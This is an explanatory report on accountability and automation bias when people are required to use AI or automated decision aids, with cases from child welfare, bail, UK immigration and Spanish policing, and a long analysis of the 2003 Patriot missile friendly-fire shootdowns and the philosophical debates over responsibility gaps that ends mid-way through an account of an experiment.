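# Accountability and over-reliance when people are required to use AI recommendations in business and the military

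## What changes when using an AI recommendation is compulsory

Many employers, public agencies and armed forces now require their staff to work with software that recommends, ranks, scores or predicts. A credit officer reads a risk score before approving a loan, a recruiter starts from a shortlist the software produced, and an intelligence officer may work from a list of suggested targets. Such software is called a decision aid because a person still makes or approves the decision. A mandate is a requirement to use it, ranging from a duty to look at the output to a ban on departing from it. Mandates raise a problem of accountability because the decision goes out under the name of the person who approves it, even though that person often cannot see how the software produced its recommendation, has little time to test it and may face consequences for rejecting it.

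The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is an ordinary example. When someone such as a teacher or relative phones in a concern, a call screener takes down the details and looks up the family in public records. Since 2016 the screener has also run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses hundreds of items in those records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the child will later enter foster care. A supervisor then decides whether to send an investigator. The supervisor may disagree with the score, but must go through a special override process to close a case that scored 18 or higher. (An override is any decision by the user that goes against the recommendation.) Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors,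 and found that pressure from the organisation was one influence on how much they relied on the score. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's Department of Human Services, says that the software fills in a default decision for the highest and some of the lowest scores, and that supervisors regularly override these defaults.

If a supervisor closes a case that scored 19 and the child comes to harm, the file will show the override and who made it. If the supervisor instead sends an investigator to a family that did not need one, the file will show that everybody followed the protocol. Tony Bader, a technology executive, points out in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a signature identifies the accountable person but not who shaped the decision.

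### Five strengths of mandate

The mildest mandate is a duty to consult the aid. Kentucky imposed one on its bail judges in June 2011. Judges had to consider a prediction of whether the defendant would miss court or be rearrested. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, the prediction now came with a recommendation not to require money for release, which judges were free to ignore. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that lenient decisions in those cases rose by about 50%. By Albright's estimate, judges had already been using the predictions in about 80% of cases before the mandate. After accounting for that, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. It also changed decisions about defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, for whom the score can have given judges little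 information. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge bears if a released defendant misses court or is rearrested. The data fit that explanation but do not record what judges feared.

A stronger mandate makes it harder to depart from a recommendation, usually by requiring a written justification. Britain's Home Office uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which cases its staff should act on next. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to *Automating the hostile environment*, in which the campaign group Privacy International interprets documents it obtained under freedom-of-information law. The group fears that officials with targets and backlogs will simply accept the recommendations. When it announced a complaint to the regulator, it also quoted lawyers for affected migrants,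 who said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. The Home Office disputes this account. It told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations, encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and leaves the final decision to the caseworker. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) accepts this, but the ICO was ruling on which documents the department could withhold and did not study how caseworkers behave.

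An employer can also limit how often staff may overrule the AI. If they may overrule it in 3% of cases and it is wrong in 5%, even a reviewer who spots every error must let through two wrong recommendations in every hundred. A quota also makes people save their overrides, because someone who uses one on a doubtful case early in the month may have none left for a plain error at the end.

When people may not depart from an AI recommendation, the software determines the outcome and the person carries it out, perhaps by pressing a button or signing a form. Albright places this at the far end of a spectrum that runs from no algorithm, to predictions alone, to explicit recommendations, to rules that dictate the result.

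Written rules do not always show which of these a worker faces. Workload, time limits, productivity quotas or the threat of discipline can make it impractical to reject advice even when the rules allow it, which creates a de facto mandate. VioGén, the system Spanish police have used since 2007 to assess the danger to victims of domestic violence, is a likely case. It assigns one of several risk levels, each tied to a set of protective measures. Spain trains its officers to overrule the score when the evidence calls for it, but they accept it about 95% of the time, officials said in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. In *AI that suggests solutions*, Sanz Gallardo (2026) attributes this acceptance rate to workload, officers' tendency to stick to the first figure they see, and the ready-made measures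 that follow from each level.

Officers should accept most scores from an accurate tool, so a 95% acceptance rate does not prove that they defer too much. A judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed is more troubling, because VioGén had scored 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. But the review covered only the worst outcomes, and it cannot show how many officers had doubts they kept to themselves. Spain reformed the system in 2025, and interviews must now record the circumstances of each case as well as the standard answers.

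### Reliance and blame

Over-reliance means following a system's advice more often than its accuracy in the case at hand justifies. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish this behaviour from trust, because people also rely on a machine to save time or avoid risk. A worker who is required to follow a system's advice may therefore do so every day without trusting it.

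Automation bias, one possible cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to accept automated advice in place of one's own checking. People may act on wrong advice or miss what the system did not flag. The opposite is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice that is correct or better than one's own judgment. Both do harm, so overriding the system is not always right. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, most of them no better than chance. By contrast, *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that children fared better when workers received a risk score and kept their discretion than when workers had no score. As well as using the score, the workers shifted investigations towards children who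 were at higher risk in ways that the score did not measure.

After an error, accountability means having to explain a decision and face consequences for it, while liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty for harm. A hotline supervisor may have to account to a manager for a closed case without being liable to anyone. Moral responsibility, which makes blame fair, depends on the person's actual position at the time. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for it. The first is causal power, which means being able to do something that would make a real difference. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation and what to do about it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, which people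 can lose when a job is too dull for anyone to stay attentive.

A mandate can weaken each of these conditions without changing who is held accountable. People lose causal power when they are forbidden to depart from the recommendation, and they lack knowledge when the aid's workings are kept secret. One result is what the literature calls a responsibility gap, in which a machine contributes to harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for blame. Another is what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control.

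Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how people feel when an AI limits their choices. They had 274 people watch videos of an autonomous delivery drone getting into trouble ten times. Each time, participants had seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. People left with a single action chose more accurately and faster than everyone else, but they felt less responsible when the drone crashed on the last flight, where no action could have saved it. The gain in accuracy is mostly a result of the study's design, because the simulated AI never removed the right action when there was one. The drop in felt responsibility is more informative. It appeared only when one action was left, with no difference between two, four and six, and participants did not hold the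 AI's developer more responsible instead. However, these were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and their feeling less responsible does not show that they were less responsible.

Onlookers may be less forgiving than decision-makers expect. In an experiment reported in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged how responsibility was divided between a decision-maker and an adviser, on a scale where 50 meant an equal split and higher scores put more on the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, human advisers scored 37.8 and AI advisers 35.7. Both scores are well below 50, so the decision-maker kept most of the responsibility, which matters more to anyone working under a mandate than the tiny gap between the scores. Kentucky's judges appear to have expected a recommendation to reduce their blame more than these onlookers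 would have allowed, although the experiment concerned advice that people could freely refuse.

### What it takes to question the advice

Institutions usually defend mandates by pointing to human oversight, in which a person monitors a system and can correct, reject or stop its output. In most workplaces that person is a lay user, who may know the job well but has no expertise in the AI system and no access to its data or workings. Job knowledge alone is not enough for a lay user to question a particular recommendation.

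A wrong date of birth or another family's record can produce a score that looks certain, and nobody can catch the mistake without seeing the inputs. Privacy International reports that Home Office systems have listed people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status in thousands of cases. Seeing the inputs may still not be enough. Hotline workers in Allegheny County can open the administrative records, but these contain hundreds of data elements per case. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the county introduced the score because the records were difficult to use systematically.

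The user also needs the aid's error rate for similar cases. An aid that is right 95% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time for newborns, or for families who have just moved to the county. For many recommendations from language models, no such rate exists because nobody can establish the right answer. A model's stated confidence is not a substitute. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, note that a model may express high confidence and yet reverse its recommendation when someone repeats the question or reorders the options. They propose using such repetitions and rewordings as a test. A lay user could try a crude version of this test, though a model can also be wrong in the same way every time.

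People also need an independent source of evidence. The hotline worker has the call itself, which the score does not take into account. A second report drawn from the same database would not be independent. Human advisers can also answer questions. A legal expert interviewed for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) observed that a defence lawyer could once cross-examine the probation officer who thought a defendant likely to reoffend, but now receives a score instead.

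The remaining needs are time and authority. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people tend to fall back on the machine's answer when checking it demands more attention than they have. Authority means that rejecting a recommendation changes the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call options that only seem to influence a system "pseudo-options", and their examples include broken stop buttons and workplaces that disregard the human's input by default.

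Being experienced at a job teaches people little about how an AI tool behaves. An experienced screener knows which details in a call are alarming, but not necessarily which records raise the tool's score or for which families the model is wrong. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises earlier research which found that screeners in Allegheny County received so little information about their tool that they made a group game of working out how it behaved. The tool also estimates the chance of foster care at some later date, whereas the screener must decide whether today's allegation warrants a visit. Expertise does help when workers know facts that the model lacks. According to the same summary, workers reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding its mistakes.

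*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that users who cannot fully check an AI's output should weigh it alongside other evidence rather than let it replace their judgment. A rule requiring people to consult the AI is consistent with that view, but a rule forbidding them to depart from its recommendation is not. Any rule that makes weighing the evidence too burdensome also conflicts with it in practice.

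### When deferring is the safer bet

People can defer too much without any error in their thinking. Take a yes-or-no choice in which the aid recommends one answer. Let p be the user's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong. Let D_f be the penalty the user suffers for wrongly following it, and D_o the penalty for wrongly overruling it. Following costs p × D_f on average, and overruling costs (1 − p) × D_o. A user who cares only about avoiding penalties will therefore overrule only when

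p > D_o / (D_o + D_f)

With equal penalties the threshold is 0.5, so the user overrules the advice whenever they think it is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty is 9 for wrongly overruling and 1 for wrongly following, the threshold rises to 0.9. A user who thinks there is a 60% chance that the advice is wrong then faces an expected penalty of 0.6 for following it and 3.6 for overruling it. They will approve a recommendation they believe is probably wrong, and an observer could easily mistake this for automation bias. If the penalties are reversed, the threshold falls to 0.1 and the user overrules a lot of good advice.

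The formula assumes that exactly one of the two answers is right, that both kinds of error are discovered, that only errors bring penalties, and that the user has a usable estimate of p. Real workplaces tend to break these assumptions in ways that encourage people to defer to the AI. Requiring a written justification adds work to every override, including the correct ones. If that burden is half as large as a penalty and the two penalties are equal, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Errors made by following the advice may also be harder to trace to one person, which reduces D_f.

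McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build a fuller model on the same logic. Suppose a judge must choose between jail and release, and that jailing a harmless defendant and releasing a dangerous one each count as a loss of 1. Without an algorithm, the judge releases anyone whose chance of offending is 50% or less. Now add a personal penalty of 8 for a release that goes wrong against a recommendation to jail. The judge will then release against that advice only if the chance of offending is 10% or less, which means being at least 90% sure that the algorithm is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess motivate the penalty by the fear of audits and repercussions. They prove that as it grows, people follow the recommendation more and make worse decisions, because they make less use of their own knowledge of the case. In some settings, decisions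 are worse with any recommendation than with none. One of their remedies is for the algorithm to give no recommendation when it is least certain. These results are theoretical, and the Kentucky data are the closest thing to a test of them.

*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) similarly argues that scarce time and productivity targets can make it rational for staff in government offices to rely on AI habitually. If that is right, training staff to be more sceptical will do little while the penalties stay the same.

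### One reviewer, 1,000 recommendations

Apart from incentives, the reviewer's ability to detect errors also matters. Suppose one person must approve 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and can detect one error in five. The reviewer catches 10 errors, and the other 40 go out under the reviewer's name.

The numbers are illustrative. The example assumes that every error is equally hard to spot, that the reviewer corrects every error they find and never spoils a correct recommendation, and that nobody else checks the work. The review is then worth having because it cuts the error rate from 5% to 4%, but that improvement is small compared with full accountability for the 40 errors that remain.

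This result depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewer never overturns a correct recommendation. If the reviewer overturns just 2% of the 950 correct ones, that adds 19 errors, for a total of 59, and the organisation would have done better with no review. The findings of Angelova and colleagues on bail judges suggest that this is a real risk.

Approval rates are a very poor measure of how well reviewers detect errors. The reviewer in the example approves 990 of 1,000 recommendations. A perfect reviewer would approve 950, but so would someone who rejected 50 at random. More time might improve detection, but properly checking all 1,000 at 20 minutes each would take more than eight 40-hour weeks.

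### Questions to ask of any case

The same questions apply to a hospital ward, an insurer's claims office and a military targeting cell:

- How strong was the requirement to use the aid, both in the written rules and in daily practice?
- What could the user check, and in how much time?
- How often did people follow the aid, and how often was it wrong when they did?
- What would it have cost the user to overrule it wrongly, and what would it have cost to follow it wrongly?
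- Who bore the consequences of the errors: the person who approved, the employer, the supplier or the people the decision was about?
- Which of the answers rest on documents or measurements, and which are allegations that someone still disputes?

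## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003 and the argument over who is to blame

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires interceptor missiles at hostile ones. Its software had classified both planes as incoming missiles, and the crews, whom the Army had trained to trust the software, acted on the classification.

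Patriot's computer compared each object's flight path and other characteristics with criteria that engineers had written in advance, and it did not use machine learning. The case is therefore a useful test for theories of blame, many of which start from machines that change their behaviour as they learn. If blame is just as hard to place when the rules are fixed, learning cannot fully explain the difficulty.

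The case also has an unusually full official record, although parts of it remain classified. Newer losses have no such record yet. Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* reports that US Central Command attributes the loss of a jet on 4 December 2026 to friendly fire, but only an inquiry could establish whether automation contributed. Central Command took 20 months to release even a summary of its findings on the F/A-18 shot down in 2003.

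### An automatic mode from another weapon

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks the threats, but the system does not fire until an operator authorises a launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts how one of the contractor's engineers told him that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. Early studies found its software unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

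During the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraq's Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step of an interception. The Army was very pleased with the results. According to Hawley, it then reduced the training and experience of its crews. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that official guidance had made automatic engagement the default by 2002.

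### One minute over Kuwait

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado, the second of a pair, was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun to descend and was at almost 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, describes what happened next.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. Patriot sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they took to be self-defence. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

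The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but the criteria were very broad. They were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than on the weapons Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Several other protections had already failed. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send the encrypted IFF challenge but had no codes loaded for the simpler, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the surrounding airspace.

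The inquiry found that the Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training had covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. Nothing in the inquiry's account suggests that a rule obliged them to fire. But the training, the time limit and the apparent danger to their own lives amounted to a de facto mandate, stronger than any an office worker is likely to face.

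### Two accounts of the second shootdown

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Crews left the computer in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of what happened next. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The centre ordered two missiles launched, and the jet's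 pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference caused the computer to display a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor's own seeker found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

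These accounts differ on whether anyone decided to fire, but in all of them the crews believed there was a missile when there was none. Hawley's account suggests why a second battery's report did so little to prevent the mistake. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create false missile tracks between them. If that happened here, both reports came from the same error, and the crews mistook them for independent confirmation.

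### What the inquiries blamed

The British inquiry listed the contributory factors without ranking them: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and training, the missing codes and communications, the Tornado's IFF fault, the planning of air routes, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, stressed that no single cause was to blame. Central Command put more weight on the British aircraft, attributing the misidentification to its failed IFF equipment, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

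The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed the whole campaign and judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The board also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. First, the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Second, air-defence systems did not share information. Third, Patriot was largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks but not a campaign with some 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

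Patriot crews shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties, a very low rate of one per 20,500. By Hawley's count, US crews fired on only 11 occasions, so two of the 11, or 18%, were aimed at friendly aircraft. That share matters to anyone deciding how far to trust the system. When real targets are rare, even a tiny error rate per aircraft can make a large share of the alarms false.

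Results also differed by how the target was labeled. Crews fired ten times at targets labeled as ballistic missiles and were right nine times. They fired once at a target labeled as an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. A single case cannot establish an error rate, and nobody had these figures in March 2003, but the difference illustrates why a system's overall record may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the kind of target an operator is facing.

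The general in charge of Army air defence had asked Hawley's laboratory why operators showed so little vigilance, which points towards the crews. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) instead traces the problem to designers who automated whatever they could and left operators to handle the rest. Operational tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but the developers did not fully correct this and the training courses never covered it. Quoting the Army's classified inquiry, Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question" and training built on rote drills. He diagnoses automation bias in the crews but warns against blaming them too much.

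Hawley has a stake in this conclusion because he warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. But his account can't fairly be dismissed as hindsight, since both his warning and the test results predate the deaths.

*Machine Failing* traces the problem further back, to procurement. The Army and its contractor, Raytheon, let soldiers test the system only when the design was almost finished and fundamental changes were too expensive. It argues that more experienced crews probably would not have reduced the risk much, because the IFF problems left them with so little time and information. This is probably too pessimistic about the Tornado, since a Patriot crew trained to expect false alarms might have waited. It is more convincing about the F/A-18, where waiting would have meant ignoring what looked like agreement between two radars.

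Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody faced charges or discipline. It also told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted over the F/A-18. But Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he did not abort the interceptor in flight. Both accounts can be true if commanders rejected the recommendation. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight bias.

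In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a new setting the Army added to the Patriot, called Weapon Safe, which replaces the standby workaround by requiring an operator's explicit consent before each launch. Training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley also reports that courses did not get much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests.

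### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as the two conditions for blaming someone. Control includes what Sterz and colleagues, in their account of moral responsibility, call causal power and self-control. Knowledge corresponds to what they call epistemic access, except that a person who did not know something may still be to blame if they should have known it. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused some acts done under force or through ignorance.

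Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argued that learning machines undermine both conditions. If a machine changes its own rules while in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame either of them. The machine cannot be blamed either, so nobody is left to hold responsible. This argument does not apply to Patriot, because its rules were fixed and people could and did test them.

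Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, and concluded that it would be unjust to hold any of them responsible. He argued that such weapons should therefore not be used at all, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. But Sparrow also held that when programmers disclose a weapon's limitations, responsibility for the resulting errors passes to those who choose to use it. Patriot fits that description fairly well, because the Army had test results showing that the software confused aircraft with missiles, and deployed the system among many aircraft with the automatic mode as the default.

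Some people far from the launcher therefore met both conditions, control and knowledge, better than the crews did. The crew that fired on the Tornado had control in the plainest sense, since holding fire would have saved the aircraft. But they did not know that they were firing at two British airmen.

The tactical director is harder to classify because his role depends on which account is right. If he ordered a launch, as Central Command says, he was in much the same position as the Tornado crew. If Hawley is right, the director also did not know what his order would do and had no meaningful control over the launch.

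### Could they have asked?

Ignorance is a weaker excuse when it is the person's own fault. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) separates the earlier failure that leaves someone ignorant, such as a doctor failing to read the medical journals, from the harmful act later done in ignorance. Any blame for the ignorance has to come from the earlier failure.

There is very little evidence of such a failure by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They could have waited, or radioed the neighbouring battery, which had a link to headquarters. They also had some reason for doubt, because their battery lacked one set of IFF codes, which made the aircraft's failure to reply weaker evidence that it was hostile. But they had a minute to decide, they believed a missile was coming for them, and the Army had not told them that the software made this kind of mistake.

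Better information might not have changed the crews' decision. Even if wrongly holding fire is no worse than wrongly firing, overruling the alarm makes sense only when the chance that it is false is above 50%, so an 18% chance is far too low. Waiting a few seconds might have settled whether the alarm was false, at a smaller risk than either firing or overruling it, but crews would have needed to know that labels change as a flight path changes, and to have practised using that knowledge.

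The tactical director had less of an excuse. The Tornado had been lost ten days earlier, and the launchers were on standby because commanders no longer trusted automatic firing. A person who commands launchers can reasonably be expected to know what "ready" will do. But whoever devised the workaround had made a single order both prepare the launchers and fire them, under conditions in which people forget things. If the director was at fault, the fault was small, despite the terrible result.

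The more serious candidates for blame are the people who knew about the misclassifications and did not pass the information on. How harshly to judge them depends on when ignorance is blameworthy, which philosophers dispute. Michael Zimmerman argues in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997) that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did while believing it to be wrong. On this view, an official who assumed that another office was dealing with the test reports would escape blame, as would almost everyone else in a large organisation. William FitzPatrick replies in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) that people can be blameworthy for ignorance they could reasonably have been expected to avoid. That is the better standard for a professional role, because someone is given the job of reading test reports so that others can rely on the reports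 having been read.

### What an order to trust does

In *On Following Orders in an Unjust War* (2007), David Estlund argues that a soldier may have a duty to obey even a mistaken command, as long as the institutions behind it are taking proper care to get the answer right. He was writing about decisions to go to war, but his reasoning also applies to a command to trust a machine. A crew cannot test the software, so it has to assume that somebody has, and that its instructions will include any known faults.

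The Army broke that bargain by teaching crews to trust Patriot even after its own tests had found the fault in the software. Crews had no way of finding this out, so the instruction still gave them a good reason to rely on the system. Much of the blame for the errors that followed therefore shifts to the people who gave that instruction.

Instructing a crew to trust the system without question shifts some of the blame from the crew to whoever gave the instruction, but not all of it. A soldier ordered to fire at a particular target can still notice that something is wrong. An instruction to trust the system discourages soldiers from looking for errors, so whoever gives it takes over the job of checking. But it hardly excuses errors that are plain to see. A crew that fired at an aircraft it had already identified as friendly could not use its training as an excuse. The law of war has its own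 rules on mistaken attacks, and Central Command's finding that a crew complied with its rules of engagement does not by itself settle who is morally to blame.

Nobody has produced an order telling crews to trust Patriot. Hawley describes how culture, training and a series of upgrades shifted the crews' role "by degrees" over 25 years, from operating the weapon to supervising it. Shifting blame away from the crews therefore spreads it among programmers, testers, trainers and commanders, each of whom may have made a modest mistake. Spatola argued in 2026 that workplace pressures in government offices can make habitual reliance on AI rational, which suggests that this is normal and that such pressures can arise without anyone deciding to create them.

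Training crews to be sceptical and leaving decisions to them would not have guaranteed safety either. The US Navy's Aegis system resembles Patriot, but the Navy taught its crews that parts of it could fail and kept the decisions with people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes nevertheless used it to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, and that the crew, under extreme stress, reported a military one descending. *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the system, whose displays were confusing and whose computer may have reassigned the airliner's track number to another aircraft.

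### Who absorbed the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Elish, draws on accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish uses the term for people who take the blame for such accidents and so protect the technology's reputation.

The Patriot crews had as little real control as the operators Elish describes. They had the formal authority to decide but very little ability to use it well, and the machine had already identified the target for them. But the official findings mostly did not blame them. Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado, and the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both wrote about criteria, codes and software. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said that he did not hold "these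 young men responsible". The recommended reprimand is the closest thing in the record to a crumple zone, because it singled out one officer for failing to stop a missile already in flight and did not address the arrangement that led to the launch.

Other military accidents fit Elish's idea better. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers. *Machine Failing* notes that the people responsible for the navigation software, whose touch-screen controls had made errors more likely, were not held accountable. The same study found that the official report on the Vincennes contained more than 70 references to the captain and none to the company that developed the system. Organisations evidently tend to create moral crumple zones when they investigate themselves, though a good inquiry can avoid doing so.

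The Patriot crews were cleared, but no designer, trainer or commander was identified as being at fault instead in the published findings.

### Owing an explanation

A person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. Bernard Williams's example is a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Nobody should punish him, but we would think badly of him if he shrugged and declined to talk about it. The soldiers who fired on the Tornado were in a similar position, and investigators took witness statements from British and American personnel.

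Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four problems in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A culpability gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed. A moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain their part in what happened, and a public accountability gap exists when officials cannot explain to citizens what happened. An active responsibility gap arises earlier, when people do not know, or do not feel, that preventing harm is their job. They add that both poor organisation and learning machines can cause such gaps.

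The public accountability gap is the clearest of these gaps in the Patriot case. Even with access to classified briefings, the Defense Science Board could not find out why a known fault in the IFF system had gone unrepaired. Central Command's summary on the F/A-18 did not explain how operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. There is also good evidence of an active responsibility gap, because testers found the misclassifications and no one made sure that crews heard about them. Faas and colleagues measured a drop in felt responsibility in their drone experiment, which suggests how such a gap might form among users too.

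Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that it is a mistake to talk of responsibility gaps. Holding someone responsible can mean blaming them, asking for their reasons or requiring them to put things right, and some of these responses remain possible even when nobody is a fitting target for blame. The aftermath of the shootdowns partly supports him. Investigators questioned people, the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire without its approval, and engineers added Weapon Safe, all without a culprit. But Tigard's argument shows only that someone could have demanded an explanation from the people who left the faults in place, not that anyone did.

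John Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and defends some of them. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) argues that some decisions involve a serious wrong whichever option people choose, and that handing them to a machine can spare people the heavy psychological and social burden of making them. Air defence seems to involve such a choice, since firing too readily kills friends and firing too slowly lets missiles through. But people chose how many false alarms to accept in return for stopping more missiles years earlier, when they set the criteria. The shootdown that night was an ordinary mistake that better criteria, working codes or a few more seconds might have prevented. Danaher's defence might excuse a commander who chose carefully between two bad error rates, but it doesn't excuse an organisation that never compared them.

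More recent work suggests that the word "gap" may be misleading. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), argues that the usual problem is how to deal with an abundance of responsible people. Herman Veluwenkamp, in *What Responsibility Gaps Are and What They Should Be* (2025), proposes splitting the concept in two, to separate cases where nobody is responsible from cases where we can't tell who is. The Patriot shootdowns seem to combine an abundance of responsible people with missing information. Many people contributed to the deaths of three airmen, and several of them probably deserve some blame, but outsiders cannot say how much each deserves. The Defense Science Board remarked that there was often too little data to identify the exact causes, and its full report is still classified.

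## Experiments on accepting wrong advice from a machine

The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns could only infer how much the soldiers' trust in the software contributed. Experimenters can measure such trust more directly by having a machine give wrong advice and counting how often people accept it. Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias, errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing something the machine did not flag).

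### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task much like an air-defence crew's. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using a guide to features such as wing and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. In each of the ten test rounds, they had only seven or ten seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. The last five rounds were harder than the first five.

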